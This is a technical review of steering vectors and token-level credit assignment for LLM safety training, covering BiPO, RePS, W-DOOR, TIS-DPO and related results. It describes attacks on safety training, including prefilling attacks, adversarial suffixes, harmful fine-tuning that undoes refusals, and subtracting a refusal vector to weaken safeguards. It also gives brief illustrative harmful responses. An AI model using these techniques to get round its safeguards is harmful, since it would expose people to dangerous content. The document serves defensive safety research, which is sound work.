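| Unsteered model | – | in the margin | in w only |
| Weight on a preferred token's gradient | 1 | βσ(−dβM) | wσ(−D) / n⁺ |
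| Weight on a rejected token's gradient | – | −βσ(−dβM) | −σ(−D) / n⁻ |

BiPO and RePS both set their weights per response, so all tokens within a response share one weight. RePS can weight the two responses in a pair differently.

### What the vector receives

Steering replaces the activation hₛ at every position s, in the prompt and in the response, with hₛ + αv. A change in v shifts all of these activations together, so the chain rule adds up their gradients:

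∂L/∂v = α Σₛ ∂L/∂hₛ

Through attention, each activation can affect every later token. Let Gₜ be the gradient of token t's log-probability with respect to the activations before it, summed over those positions, and let aₜ be the token's weight from the table. A training step then moves v in the direction

α Σₜ aₜ Gₜ

where the sum covers the tokens of both responses if the loss uses pairs. The reference policy's log-probabilities don't depend on v, so they contribute nothing to Gₜ. They affect only the sigmoid, and through it the weight of the whole pair.

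Token-level credit assignment can produce a different vector because changing the token weights changes the direction of this sum. Suppose a refusal has three tokens with gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Equal weights give (1, 2). Training on the first token alone gives (1, 0), which is 63 degrees away.

However, the finished vector does not show what each token contributed. Steering adds the same αv at every position, so no loss can train the vector to push towards refusal at the first token and switch off at the tenth.

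Any difference in steering's effect between tokens has to come from context. The same shift can decide how a response opens and have almost no effect later. For example, if steering adds 2 to the score of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, and only one other word competes with it, the probability of "I" rises from 50% to 88% where the two scores are equal. Where "I" is 8 points behind, as it might be in the middle of a sentence, its probability rises from 0.03% to 0.25%.

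*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) examines how much of a refusal vector's effect depends on context. An attention head assigns weights to earlier tokens and passes on information from them according to those weights. For a given head, the vector's direct contribution to that information always has the same direction, and only its size varies with the text. When Cheng and colleagues froze every head's weights at their unsteered values, a difference-in-means vector lost only 8.83% of its effectiveness on average across three models. Steering therefore works mostly without redirecting the model's attention, although later layers can still respond differently in different contexts.

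Steering every turn of a dialogue at the same strength can make some turns worse. In *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) trained a vector to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write like particular human tutors. Steering raised the average similarity in meaning to the real tutor's messages from 0.385 to 0.426 in the middle of a dialogue, where the teaching happens, but lowered it from 0.392 to 0.321 in the opening turns, which are mostly greetings. Lee and colleagues suggest using a lower strength for such generic turns.

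A learned strength for each token could in principle do this automatically. Wu and colleagues tried both a continuous strength and one chosen from a fixed set, but neither produced a significant gain. Cai and colleagues saw an improvement from varying the strength by token, but at layers near the output.

### Summed log-probabilities and response length

Lee and colleagues used a loss much like BiPO's, but without the random sign and with an adjustable strength for each of 21 tutors. The preferred response was the tutor's real message, and the rejected one came from a fine-tuned model that imitated the average tutor. At full strength, the steered model wrote longer messages. They attribute this to the loss summing log-probabilities without dividing by length, which lets long responses produce larger margins.

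Counting the model's decisions to continue or stop shows why this is plausible. If the preferred response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 10, both including the end marker, they contain 39 and 9 decisions to continue, and one each to stop. A summed loss rewards continuing 39 times and penalises it 9 times, for a balance of +30, while the two decisions to stop cancel out. If the loss instead averages over each response's tokens, the balance for continuing is only 39/40 − 9/10 = +0.075. These counts overstate the effect, because a token that is already almost certain has a tiny gradient, but they show the direction of the bias.

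Lee and colleagues dealt with the problem by lowering the steering strength at inference, using half strength for their examples. When the strength increased from 0.3 to 1, a language-model judge preferred the steered message in 58.2% of comparisons, up from 53.6%, but overlap with the tutor's actual wording fell at the higher strengths. They didn't train a length-normalised version, so their explanation is untested.

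In safety data the refusal is usually the shorter response, so the bias should be reversed. With a refusal of 20 tokens, a harmful answer of 300 and β = 0.1, BiPO starts training with a weight of 0.05 on each refusal token and −0.05 on each token of the harmful answer. The weights add up to 1 for the refusal and −15 for the harmful answer. Much of the update then comes from making the harmful answer less likely, which doesn't necessarily make the refusal more likely. RePS with w = 1 gives each response the same total weight, so a refusal token counts 15 times as much as a token in the harmful answer.

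Answer length can also distort the evaluation. Wu and colleagues got higher steering scores when they left the end marker out of training. They suspect the judging models scored answers higher just for being longer.

### BiPO on jailbreaks and personas

Cao and colleagues tested BiPO as a defence for Llama-2-7b-chat. They trained the vector on 320 questions from AdvBench, pairing each harmful answer with several stock refusals, some of them only the opening of a sentence. They then tested it on 100 other questions followed by an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that an attacker optimises until the model complies.

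| Steering towards refusal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Vector computed from multiple-choice answers | 16% |
| Vector computed from free-form responses | 3% |
| BiPO | 0% |

BiPO beat the better of the computed vectors by three questions, too few to establish that training on preferences helped. The attacker had also tuned the suffixes on the unsteered model, which makes the test easier for any defence that changes the model. The paper gives no over-refusal rate for this vector. In its tests of four persona vectors, steering had little effect on general knowledge, with accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU between 45.4% and 46.0%, compared with 45.9% without steering.

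The persona experiments provide better evidence that BiPO's vectors work in both directions. GPT-4 rated the model's interest in gaining power on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. Cao and colleagues also used ordinary DPO to train LoRA additions to the weights on the same power-seeking data. Scaling or reversing those additions gave a narrower range of behaviour than scaling the vector.

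### RePS on concepts and suppression

Wu and colleagues compared the losses on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Language-model judges rate how well each answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. The final score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The researchers trained each vector on 72 pairs, chose its strength on one set of instructions and scored it on another. The Gemma-2 columns give the layer where they added the vector.

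| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Token prediction | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
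| Written instructions (no vector) | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

RePS beat token prediction in every column, but four of the six gaps are smaller than 0.05. Repeated runs on a small development set differed by up to that much.

Comparing whole responses doesn't by itself explain BiPO's very low scores, because RePS also compares them. Wu and colleagues think that BiPO's reference policy holds the steered model too close to its original behaviour. The strength used in training is another possible cause. For RePS and token prediction on Gemma-2, they drew a random strength between 2 and 20 at each step, but they trained BiPO at strength 1. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), token-prediction vectors trained at a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.072 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.024 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.663 and 0.788 with random strengths.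 BiPO might also have scored much higher with random strengths.

A fair comparison also requires choosing a strength for each vector after training, because vectors trained with different losses can differ in length as well as direction. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds for small vectors in which the desired behaviour increases in proportion to the vector's length, while helpfulness falls with the square of the length. A loss that merely produces longer vectors could therefore look both more effective and more harmful to helpfulness at a fixed strength.

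To test suppression, Wu and colleagues applied the vectors with negative strength to prompts that called for the concept. A high score means the answer leaves out the concept while remaining fluent and relevant. On Gemma-2, token prediction scored slightly higher than RePS in all four settings, by at most 0.054. On the larger Gemma-3 models, RePS scored 1.035 and 1.031, compared with 0.912 and 0.940 for token prediction. A written instruction to avoid the concept scored higher than both methods, at 1.297 and 1.258.

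The written instruction did much worse when the user told the model to ignore it. Wu and colleagues tested this by trying to suppress each of 20 style and format rules, such as including hashtags or writing only in capitals.

| Defence | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Instruction after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Token-prediction vector | 0.728 | 0.700 |
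| RePS vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

A second attack filled the prompt with up to 200 examples of the forbidden behaviour. On Gemma-3-12B, the RePS vector resisted this attack much better than an instruction placed before the user's message and about as well as one placed after it. This is relevant to jailbreaks because a user who can argue against an instruction still can't remove a vector through the prompt. However, suppressing hashtags is much simpler than recognising and refusing dangerous requests.

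Wu and colleagues also compared what the vectors learn under the two losses. At excessive steering strength, RePS vectors produced fragments of coherent phrases, while token-prediction vectors produced repeated words. From this, Wu and colleagues conclude that RePS learns "sequence-level steering directions". Their other measurements give less support to this idea. Vectors trained for the same concept with the two losses had high cosine similarity and promoted similar words, and the judges' fluency ratings fell similarly for both as the strength increased. The formula predicts similar vectors when w is large, because the two losses are then nearly the same.

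### Three refusal vectors in the same layer

Cheng and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a controlled comparison on refusal. For each of two models, they computed a difference-in-means vector and trained two more vectors at the same layer, one by token prediction and one with the first half of RePS. They trained these two on responses to the same 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. To get refusals of harmless prompts, they told the model to treat the question as dangerous.

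They then added each vector while the model answered 100 harmless prompts, and counted the responses that contained no stock refusal phrase:

| Vector | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Difference-in-means | 0% | 3% |
| Token prediction | 3% | 0% |
| RePS | 0% | 0% |

All three vectors can make the models refuse almost anything. The test cannot rank the losses, because even the vector computed without training succeeds nearly every time. It also measures only how well the vectors cause refusal, whereas a ranking relevant to safety would need to compare them at a strength where the model still answers harmless questions. Subtracting a refusal vector weakens refusals, so the technique can also undermine a model's safety training.

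The vectors had similar effects but pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. These similarities are higher than chance would produce, since two random directions in the Llama model's 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, but much lower than the high similarity Wu and colleagues found. The weight w may explain part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues multiplied the log-probability gap in w by a small constant, and for the chosen Llama vector this constant was so small that w was always 1. Their preference loss was therefore a real comparison of two responses and was less like token prediction.

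Cheng and colleagues traced the vectors' effects through the connections between the model's attention heads and other components. At each position in the response, they estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference between the steered and unsteered choice of next token, then averaged the estimates across positions. The connections that contribute most form a circuit. About 10% of Gemma's connections and 11% of Llama's were enough to reproduce 85% of the difference-in-means vector's effect.

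The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90%, measured as the share of the smaller circuit's connections that also appeared in the larger one. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another vector, whereas a random circuit twice the size reproduced less than 10%.

Vectors can differ in direction and still use the same circuit if most of their entries have little effect. Steering kept most of its effect when Cheng and colleagues set the least important entries to zero, about 85% of all entries on Gemma and 96% on Llama. The three vectors shared more of their important entries than expected by chance. A low cosine similarity between a token-level and a sequence-level vector is therefore weak evidence that they do different things. However, some of the agreement may come from the training data, because it included responses that the researchers generated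 by steering with the difference-in-means vector.

The choice of training tokens had a clearer effect than the choice of loss. The stored responses were 512 tokens long, but Cheng and colleagues report much better results from training on only the first 64. They give no figures for the improvement and attribute it to refusals appearing early in the response. Cutting off the response sets aₜ to zero for the other 448 tokens in the sum that v receives. This token-level choice can be made as easily with a whole-response loss as with token prediction. It also makes long responses equal in length, which removes much of the difference between sums and averages.

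### Adding the vector only to the prompt

Bao and colleagues changed where the vector is added instead of changing the token weights. Their method adds it only to a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. The gradient therefore sums over only those positions, although each term still includes contributions from every response token. At inference, the vector influences the response only through the model's attention to the changed prompt.

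They trained both kinds of vector with token prediction and with SimPO, a preference loss that compares average log-probabilities and uses no reference policy. The steering scores below come from AxBench. The mathematics columns give the percentage of school maths problems the model solves while a vector steers it towards an unrelated concept.

| Model and positions | Steering score, token prediction | Steering score, SimPO | Maths, token prediction | Maths, SimPO |
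|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, all | 0.736 | 0.769 | 10.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, prompt only | 0.758 | 0.803 | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, all | 0.821 | 0.886 | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompt only | 0.859 | 0.905 | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, all | 0.919 | 0.982 | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompt only | 1.049 | 1.102 | 78.2% | 79.2% |

Without steering, the models solved 79%, 93% and 97% of the problems. The preference loss gave a higher steering score in all six rows, by 0.03 to 0.07. It changed mathematics accuracy by at most about 5 points, while restricting the vector to the prompt prevented a loss of 40 to 72 points.

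The choice of training loss affected MMLU scores more for vectors applied at all positions than for prompt-only vectors. With vectors at all positions, Gemma-2-9B scored 41.3% when they were trained with SimPO and 54.2% when they were trained by token prediction. With prompt-only vectors, the two losses gave scores within 2 points of each other on every model. The extra damage from SimPO may reflect stronger steering, because models steered with its vectors at all positions also expressed the concept more successfully in their maths answers.

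Prompt-only steering can be less robust than steering at all positions, which matters for safety. On maths prompts of around 1,000 tokens, the small Gemma model's steering score was 0.39 with a prompt-only SimPO vector and 0.70 with one applied at all positions. For Qwen2.5-32B, the prompt-only vector scored higher, at 1.08 against 0.90. When Bao and colleagues added requests to avoid the concept, full-strength SimPO vectors applied at all positions were the most resistant. A prompt-only refusal vector might therefore preserve more of a model's ability but fail more easily on a long or hostile prompt, at least in smaller models.

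## Credit assignment within a safe or unsafe response

Cheng and colleagues got better refusal vectors by training on only the first 64 tokens of each response, which suggests that some tokens matter more than others to whether a response is safe. A judge's score doesn't show which ones. It is one number for a response of n tokens, and training has to turn it into n weights, A₁ to Aₙ, for the update

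Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Credit assignment is the problem of choosing a weight for each token. REINFORCE gives every token the same weight, the advantage of the whole response. Ideally, a token's weight would be how much choosing it raised or lowered the expected score.

### Equal credit is correct on average but noisy

Weighting all tokens equally produces updates even for tokens that did not affect the score, but these updates cancel out over many responses sampled from the current model. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so the average of ∇ log π over tokens sampled at a position is exactly zero. If the choice of token there does not affect the score, each candidate receives good and bad scores in the same proportion, so the updates from that position average to zero. The REINFORCE update is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average is the true gradient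 of the expected score.

A single update can still be mostly noise. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and the model chooses between two equally likely words at each position. It refuses only if it picks the refusing word at both of the first two positions, which happens a quarter of the time. The reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is 0.25, so the advantage is +0.75 or −0.25. Each position has its own adjustable score, with a gradient of +0.5 or −0.5 depending on the word drawn.

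On average, an update moves each of the two decisive scores by 0.125 towards refusal and leaves the other 98 unchanged. But in a single response, each of those 98 scores moves by 0.125 or 0.375 in a random direction. Averaging over a batch shrinks the random part, but the batch needs 149 responses before the random part is as small as the useful part. If only the two decisive tokens received credit, two responses would be enough.

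The example exaggerates the problem, because most words in a real response are nearly certain given the words before them, and their gradients are tiny. But a steering vector has no separate score for each position, so gradients from irrelevant words change the same few thousand numbers that are trained to produce refusals.

The cancellation also depends on fresh responses. In a stored set of preference pairs, a word unrelated to safety cancels only if it is about as common in preferred responses as in rejected ones.

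*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the expected squared size of the update grows at least in proportion to the response's length, so longer responses change the model more than shorter ones. It also argues that the noise is worst for early tokens. The paper's formula doesn't establish this, because it multiplies the reward by a discount that can only shrink it for early tokens. The noise could still be worst there if the value network predicts the reward poorly at the start of a response.

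### Whether a few tokens decide safety

Token-level credit is meant to remove most of this noise. The argument for it has three premises: a few tokens determine whether a response is safe, a method can find those tokens, and giving them extra weight also makes the model safer against prompts and attacks outside the training data.

The best-known evidence that a few tokens decide whether a response is safe comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025). They call training "shallow safety alignment" when it changes a model's probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of its response, just enough to start a refusal. They tested models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

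Qi and colleagues then forced the base versions of these models, which had no safety training, to begin their responses with a refusal phrase. The table gives the share of harmful responses.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
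| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

Much of the effect of safety training comes from a few words of refusal at the start of a response. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained and base models over harmful answers and found that they differed far more at the first few tokens than later. This leaves safety-trained models open to prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the harmful opening grew longer.

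Fine-tuning can quickly undo shallow alignment. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 76.4% in four gradient steps and to 87.9% in six. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, because people don't naturally write example responses that start out harmful and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets no penalty for what it would write after a harmful opening. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add that gradients contribute to the problem because they weaken at later positions. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* proposes that safety alignment teaches an implicit choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it.

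However, the concentration in the opening words that Qi and colleagues found is a weakness, and a method that gave those words still more credit could make alignment even shallower. Decisive tokens also occur later in a response, such as the "However" that a model might use to switch to refusing after a harmful start, but ordinary training data rarely contain them.

Qi and colleagues added training examples in which the response begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. In Bach and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, training on such examples reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 23.0% to 0.8%. Bach and colleagues' own method, which also penalises selected tokens, reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the improvement therefore did not require token-level credit.

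The order of the training material can matter too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged curriculum and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Total suppression was about three times as large with the curriculum. The gain extended beyond the opening tokens, with average suppression at positions 20 to 100 rising from 3.3 to 9.0.

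### How methods find the important tokens

Most methods look for tokens whose probability differs between two models, or between two versions of one model. Which models or versions they compare varies by method.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, start from a loss called DOOR:

L = −log π(y⁺ | x, y⁻₁, …, y⁻ₖ) − (2/β) · log σ( −β · [ log π(y⁻ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

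The first part trains the model to continue with the refusal y⁺ after the first k tokens of a harmful answer y⁻, with k drawn at random. The second part lowers the probability of the harmful answer. A variant, W-DOOR, multiplies each refusal token's term in the first part by a weight

wₜ = ( π_DPO(y⁺ₜ | …) / π_ref(y⁺ₜ | …) )^(1/τ)

where π_DPO is a model already trained with DPO and the dots stand for the preceding text. With τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, a token that DPO made 30 times as likely gets a weight of 2.0, and one that it made half as likely gets 0.87. The emphasis is fairly mild.

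TIS-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, puts weights on both responses. It compares a model π⁺ that leans towards good responses with a model π⁻ that leans towards bad ones:

wₜ = exp( μ · clamp( log π⁺(yₜ | …) − log π⁻(yₜ | …), −0.5, 1.5 ) )

The clamp function keeps the difference between −0.5 and 1.5. The constant μ is 1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. In a refusal, a word that is three times as likely under π⁺ as under π⁻ gets a weight of 3, and no word gets more than 4.5. In a harmful answer, weights range from 0.22 for words typical of good responses to 1.65 for words typical of bad ones. The loss multiplies each token's log-ratio in the DPO margin by that token's weight, and also includes a weighted version of TDPO's divergence term.

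Liu and colleagues tried three ways to get the contrasting pair. They gave one model opposite instructions (to be a "harmless" or a "harmful" assistant), fine-tuned one model on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones, and trained two models with DPO, one with the preferred and rejected responses swapped.

T-REG, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced, also uses opposite instructions. The model sees its own answer and a request to rewrite it for the better or for the worse, and the token's reward is

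rₜ = σ( log π(yₜ | better, …) − log π(yₜ | worse, …) ) − 0.5

T-REG's token reward rₜ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Training adds the term −Σₜ β rₜ log π(yₜ | …), scaled for each pair, to the DPO loss. Because rₜ can be negative, T-REG can lower the probability of a bad token in a preferred response and raise the probability of a good token in a rejected one. The weights in W-DOOR and TIS-DPO are always positive, so they change the size of a token's update but not its direction.

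TLRS-DPO, from Ji and Wan, looks for outliers in the rejected response. A token's risk rₜ is its log-ratio between the policy and the reference, with negative values set to zero (or a smoothed version of this). The method flags every token for which

rₜ ≥ m + κ · median( |rₜ − m| )

where m is the median risk in the response and κ sets how strict the test is. It then adds the flagged tokens' average risk to the DPO loss as a penalty, which grows during training. In the earlier worked example, the rejected tokens had log-ratios of −1.5, +0.2 and +0.1. Their risks are 0, 0.2 and 0.1, so with κ = 1 the threshold is 0.2 and only the second token is flagged.

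"Risk" here means that training has made a token of a rejected response more likely. It doesn't measure harm, so a dangerous instruction has zero risk if the policy and the reference model are equally likely to produce it.

S2T-RLHF divides the score of a newly generated response between sentences and then between tokens. To see how much a sentence matters, Chen and colleagues delete one word from it at a time, in up to three ways, and record the changes in the reward and in the sentence's internal representation. From these they estimate an influence vector for each sentence. A bargaining formula then gives each sentence a positive share of the reward, and a small network divides that share between the sentence's tokens. If wₜ is the token's resulting share of the whole reward and w̄ is the average share, its advantage is

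Aₜ = A · [ (1 − λ) + λ · clip( wₜ / w̄ ) ]

where A is the whole response's advantage, clip limits extreme ratios, and λ sets how far the method departs from equal credit. With λ = 0.5, a token with twice the average share gets an advantage of 1.5A.

When the influence vectors of two sentences are at right angles, the bargaining formula makes their shares proportional to the vectors' lengths. If the lengths are 4 and 1, the shares are 80% and 20%. Reversing a vector doesn't change its length, so a sentence that greatly improves a response can get the same share as one that greatly harms it.

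### How accurate the token weights are

Researchers have hardly tested whether these weights fall on the right tokens. Zhou and colleagues checked T-REG's weights on three examples and say they know of no benchmark for token-level rewards. In one example, the user wanted only the first letter of "Test" in capitals, but the response used capitals throughout. DPO's log-ratio gave the mistake a positive reward, while T-REG gave it a negative one.

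W-DOOR and the best version of TIS-DPO both take their weights from DPO-trained models, but DPO learns from comparisons of complete responses, which don't determine the rewards of individual tokens. Zhao and colleagues show examples in which W-DOOR's weights emphasise words like "cannot", along with some noise. Without the harmful openings in the training data, most of the weight fell on words with no clear connection to safety.

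The studies also disagree about the best source of weights. Zhou and colleagues got slightly better results from opposite instructions than from a DPO model, whereas Liu and colleagues found instructions much worse. The data may explain this, because Zhou and colleagues scored text that the model itself had written, while Liu and colleagues' main datasets contained text from elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues switched to text generated by the model, weights from instructions raised the share of safe responses from DPO's 49.8% to 68.3%, but weights from a pair of DPO models raised it to 81.3%.

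Important tokens may also look ordinary. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that a base model favours more than its safety-trained version does on harmful prompts. The most common were the end marker, brackets, line breaks and quotation marks. Penalising all the tokens the base model favours more during generation cut the success rate of four-token prefilling attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. The penalty moves the model away from the base model at every position, so the result doesn't prove that punctuation matters for safety, but it is a reason not to pick tokens by how dangerous they look.

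*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm is much easier to read from its activations at an inserted marker, like the one that normally opens the assistant's turn, than from those at the response tokens. The signal at the marker gets clearer as a harmful response gets longer. Methods that judge each token by its own probability might therefore miss information about the whole text that the model's activations already contain.

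### Whether token weights make models safer

The comparison of DOOR with W-DOOR comes closest to isolating the effect of the weights. The table gives attack success rates. "Refusal training" is supervised fine-tuning on refusals, including refusals that follow a harmful opening. The GCG algorithm generates the adversarial suffixes, and multi-turn attacks build up to the harmful request over several messages.

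| Training | Llama-3-8B: prefilling | Suffix | Multi-turn | Gemma-2-2B: prefilling | Suffix | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 34.6% | 19.0% | 55.4% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 44.6% |
| Refusal training | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 1.0% | 15.6% | 50.5% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 52.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 34.7% |

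W-DOOR clearly beats DPO, but DOOR achieves most of the gain on prefilling attacks without the weights. On Llama, replacing DPO with DOOR lowered the attack success rate by 15.5 points, and adding the weights lowered it by another 2.1. The weights made almost no difference against suffix attacks, which were not used in training. The multi-turn results are better evidence that weighting generalises, at least on Gemma, where it lowered attack success by 18 points. On Llama it lowered attack success by only 4 points, or about four conversations.

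The weights may not account for all of this improvement. As printed, W-DOOR's loss also applies the penalty on the harmful answer to each token separately, whereas DOOR applies it to the complete answer. The exact weights also seem to matter little, because Zhao and colleagues found similar robustness to prefilling with other values of τ and a different weighting function. The share of harmless requests refused rose from 40.7% with DOOR to 44.0% with W-DOOR. The paper gives the same two figures for both models, which could be a copying error.

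Liu and colleagues report a much larger effect for TIS-DPO. They trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and used Llama Guard to count safe responses to harmful prompts.

| Source of the token weights | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 74.4% | 81.2% |
| Random | 21% | – |
| Equal | 74.9% | – |
| Opposite instructions | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| Two fine-tuned models | 89.6% | 93.6% |
| Two DPO models | 96.7% | 98.7% |

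With the same data and loss, replacing equal token weights with estimated ones raised the share of safe responses on Llama by 22 points. This is the strongest result in favour of token-level credit, although the method requires training two extra DPO models first, which takes considerable compute. The figure for opposite instructions on Llama is less certain, because that row of the paper's results is identical to TDPO's on all eight measures other than the win rates.

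Random weights may have done far worse than no credit assignment because some of them were negative. Liu and colleagues write that they drew the weights between the two clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If that is literally true, a quarter of the weights were negative and trained their tokens in the wrong direction. Positive weights on the wrong tokens might do much less harm.

In Ji and Wan's own comparison, averaged over three runs, 86.8% of TLRS-DPO's responses were safe, against 76.2% for DPO, 82.9% for TIS-DPO and 83.6% for T-REG. TIS-DPO's lead over DPO is only 6.7 points here, but Ji and Wan don't say which of TIS-DPO's three versions they used, and their models differ from those in Liu and colleagues' tests. In an ablation on PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the token scores lowered TLRS-DPO's accuracy from 73.1% to 66.5%, close to DPO's 64.8%. T-REG's original experiments tested general instruction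 following, not safety, so Ji and Wan's comparison is the main evidence on its value for safety.

### The argument for whole-response credit

Defenders of whole-response credit can accept these results but object that they depend on training pairs that mostly contrast a clear refusal with a clearly harmful answer. The parts of a response can be harmful together even if none is harmful alone, and a response that starts as a refusal can later comply. Estimated token rewards also add a source of error, which the policy may learn to exploit.

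Qi and colleagues' table shows that the second problem occurs. After "I cannot", the base Llama model still gave a harmful response 16.4% of the time. The safety-trained version never did, so the problem may be rare in well-trained models. But rewarding refusal words during training could bring it back, because a policy can earn that reward in its first sentence and then comply. This is less likely to work with judges that read the whole response. For example, the judge that Zhao and colleagues used for suffix attacks has an explicit rule that warnings don't excuse harmful content.

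However, assigning credit to the whole response doesn't correct an inaccurate score. If the judge fails to detect harm, both approaches reinforce it, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

### Three test responses

Three short responses show where the two approaches differ:

- Plain refusal: "I can't help with that."
- Refusal followed by compliance: "I can't help with that. But the back window is easy to open", followed by working instructions for a break-in.
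- Harmless sentences that form a dangerous procedure: "Pour the first cleaner into the bucket. Add the second. Close the door." Each sentence would suit a cleaning guide, but these two products react to give off a poisonous gas.

Assume that the judge scores the plain refusal +1 and the others −1, with a baseline of zero.

For the plain refusal, equal credit raises the probability of every word. Token-level credit raises "can't" more than the rest, which speeds up learning if the weight is right. Both methods carry little risk here because every word belongs to a good response.

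In the refusal followed by compliance, giving every token equal credit also makes the opening "I can't help with that" less likely. Training on many new responses corrects this, since the same opening usually leads to a plain refusal and a score of +1. In a stored dataset, the choice of pair can also correct it. If the plain refusal is the preferred response and the refusal followed by compliance is the rejected one, their shared opening cancels in the DPO gradient. The gradient then comes only from the point where one response ends and the other continues with "But", so an ordinary whole-response loss assigns the credit correctly without token weights.

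The token-level methods vary more on this response. TIS-DPO would probably give the refusal words a low weight, but would still push them down. S2T-RLHF also gives every token a negative advantage, because its shares are all positive. TLRS-DPO could do the most damage, because if safety training has made "can't" much more likely than under the reference, "can't" is an outlier in a rejected response and the method penalises it as a risk. T-REG could in principle reward the refusal and penalise the rest. But its rewriting instructions cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity, not safety, so it might mark the refusal as unhelpful.

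Token-level credit can in principle detect the harmful combination in the cleaning instructions, because a token's probability depends on all the text before it. Whole-response credit is therefore not clearly better here, even though no single word stands out. If π⁻ is more likely than π⁺ to complete a dangerous procedure, the difference could appear at "Add the second", where the instructions become harmful. This works only if the probabilities of the models being compared reflect the danger. Otherwise, the weights will be close to equal or will follow irrelevant differences in style. S2T-RLHF would probably assign nearly equal credit, because removing a key word from any of the three sentences could break the procedure.

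When every token gets equal credit, training also makes the harmless phrase "Pour the first cleaner into the bucket" less likely. When training uses new responses, high-scoring safe cleaning advice can offset this if the training prompts include requests for such advice. A dataset with only harmful prompts has nothing to offset it.

### Sentences and mixed levels

A compromise is to assign credit to units larger than a token. Chen and colleagues argue that people judge claims, instructions and refusals, which are often sentences, and that dividing one noisy score into token rewards amplifies the noise. They tested this by training Gemma-2-9B with ordinary PPO, with the score divided among sentences only, with it divided among tokens only, and with both divisions.

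In the first 1,000 steps, PPO's objective changed by an average of 0.0113 between measurements with ordinary PPO, 0.0062 with token shares, 0.0013 with sentence shares and 0.0010 with both kinds of share. The reported spread across measurements was much larger than these averages, so the ranking is uncertain. Late in training, token shares moved the model furthest from the reference policy. In one run at a higher learning rate, the training reward fell below zero with ABC and SCAR, two competing methods that assign credit directly to tokens, while S2T-RLHF stayed stable.

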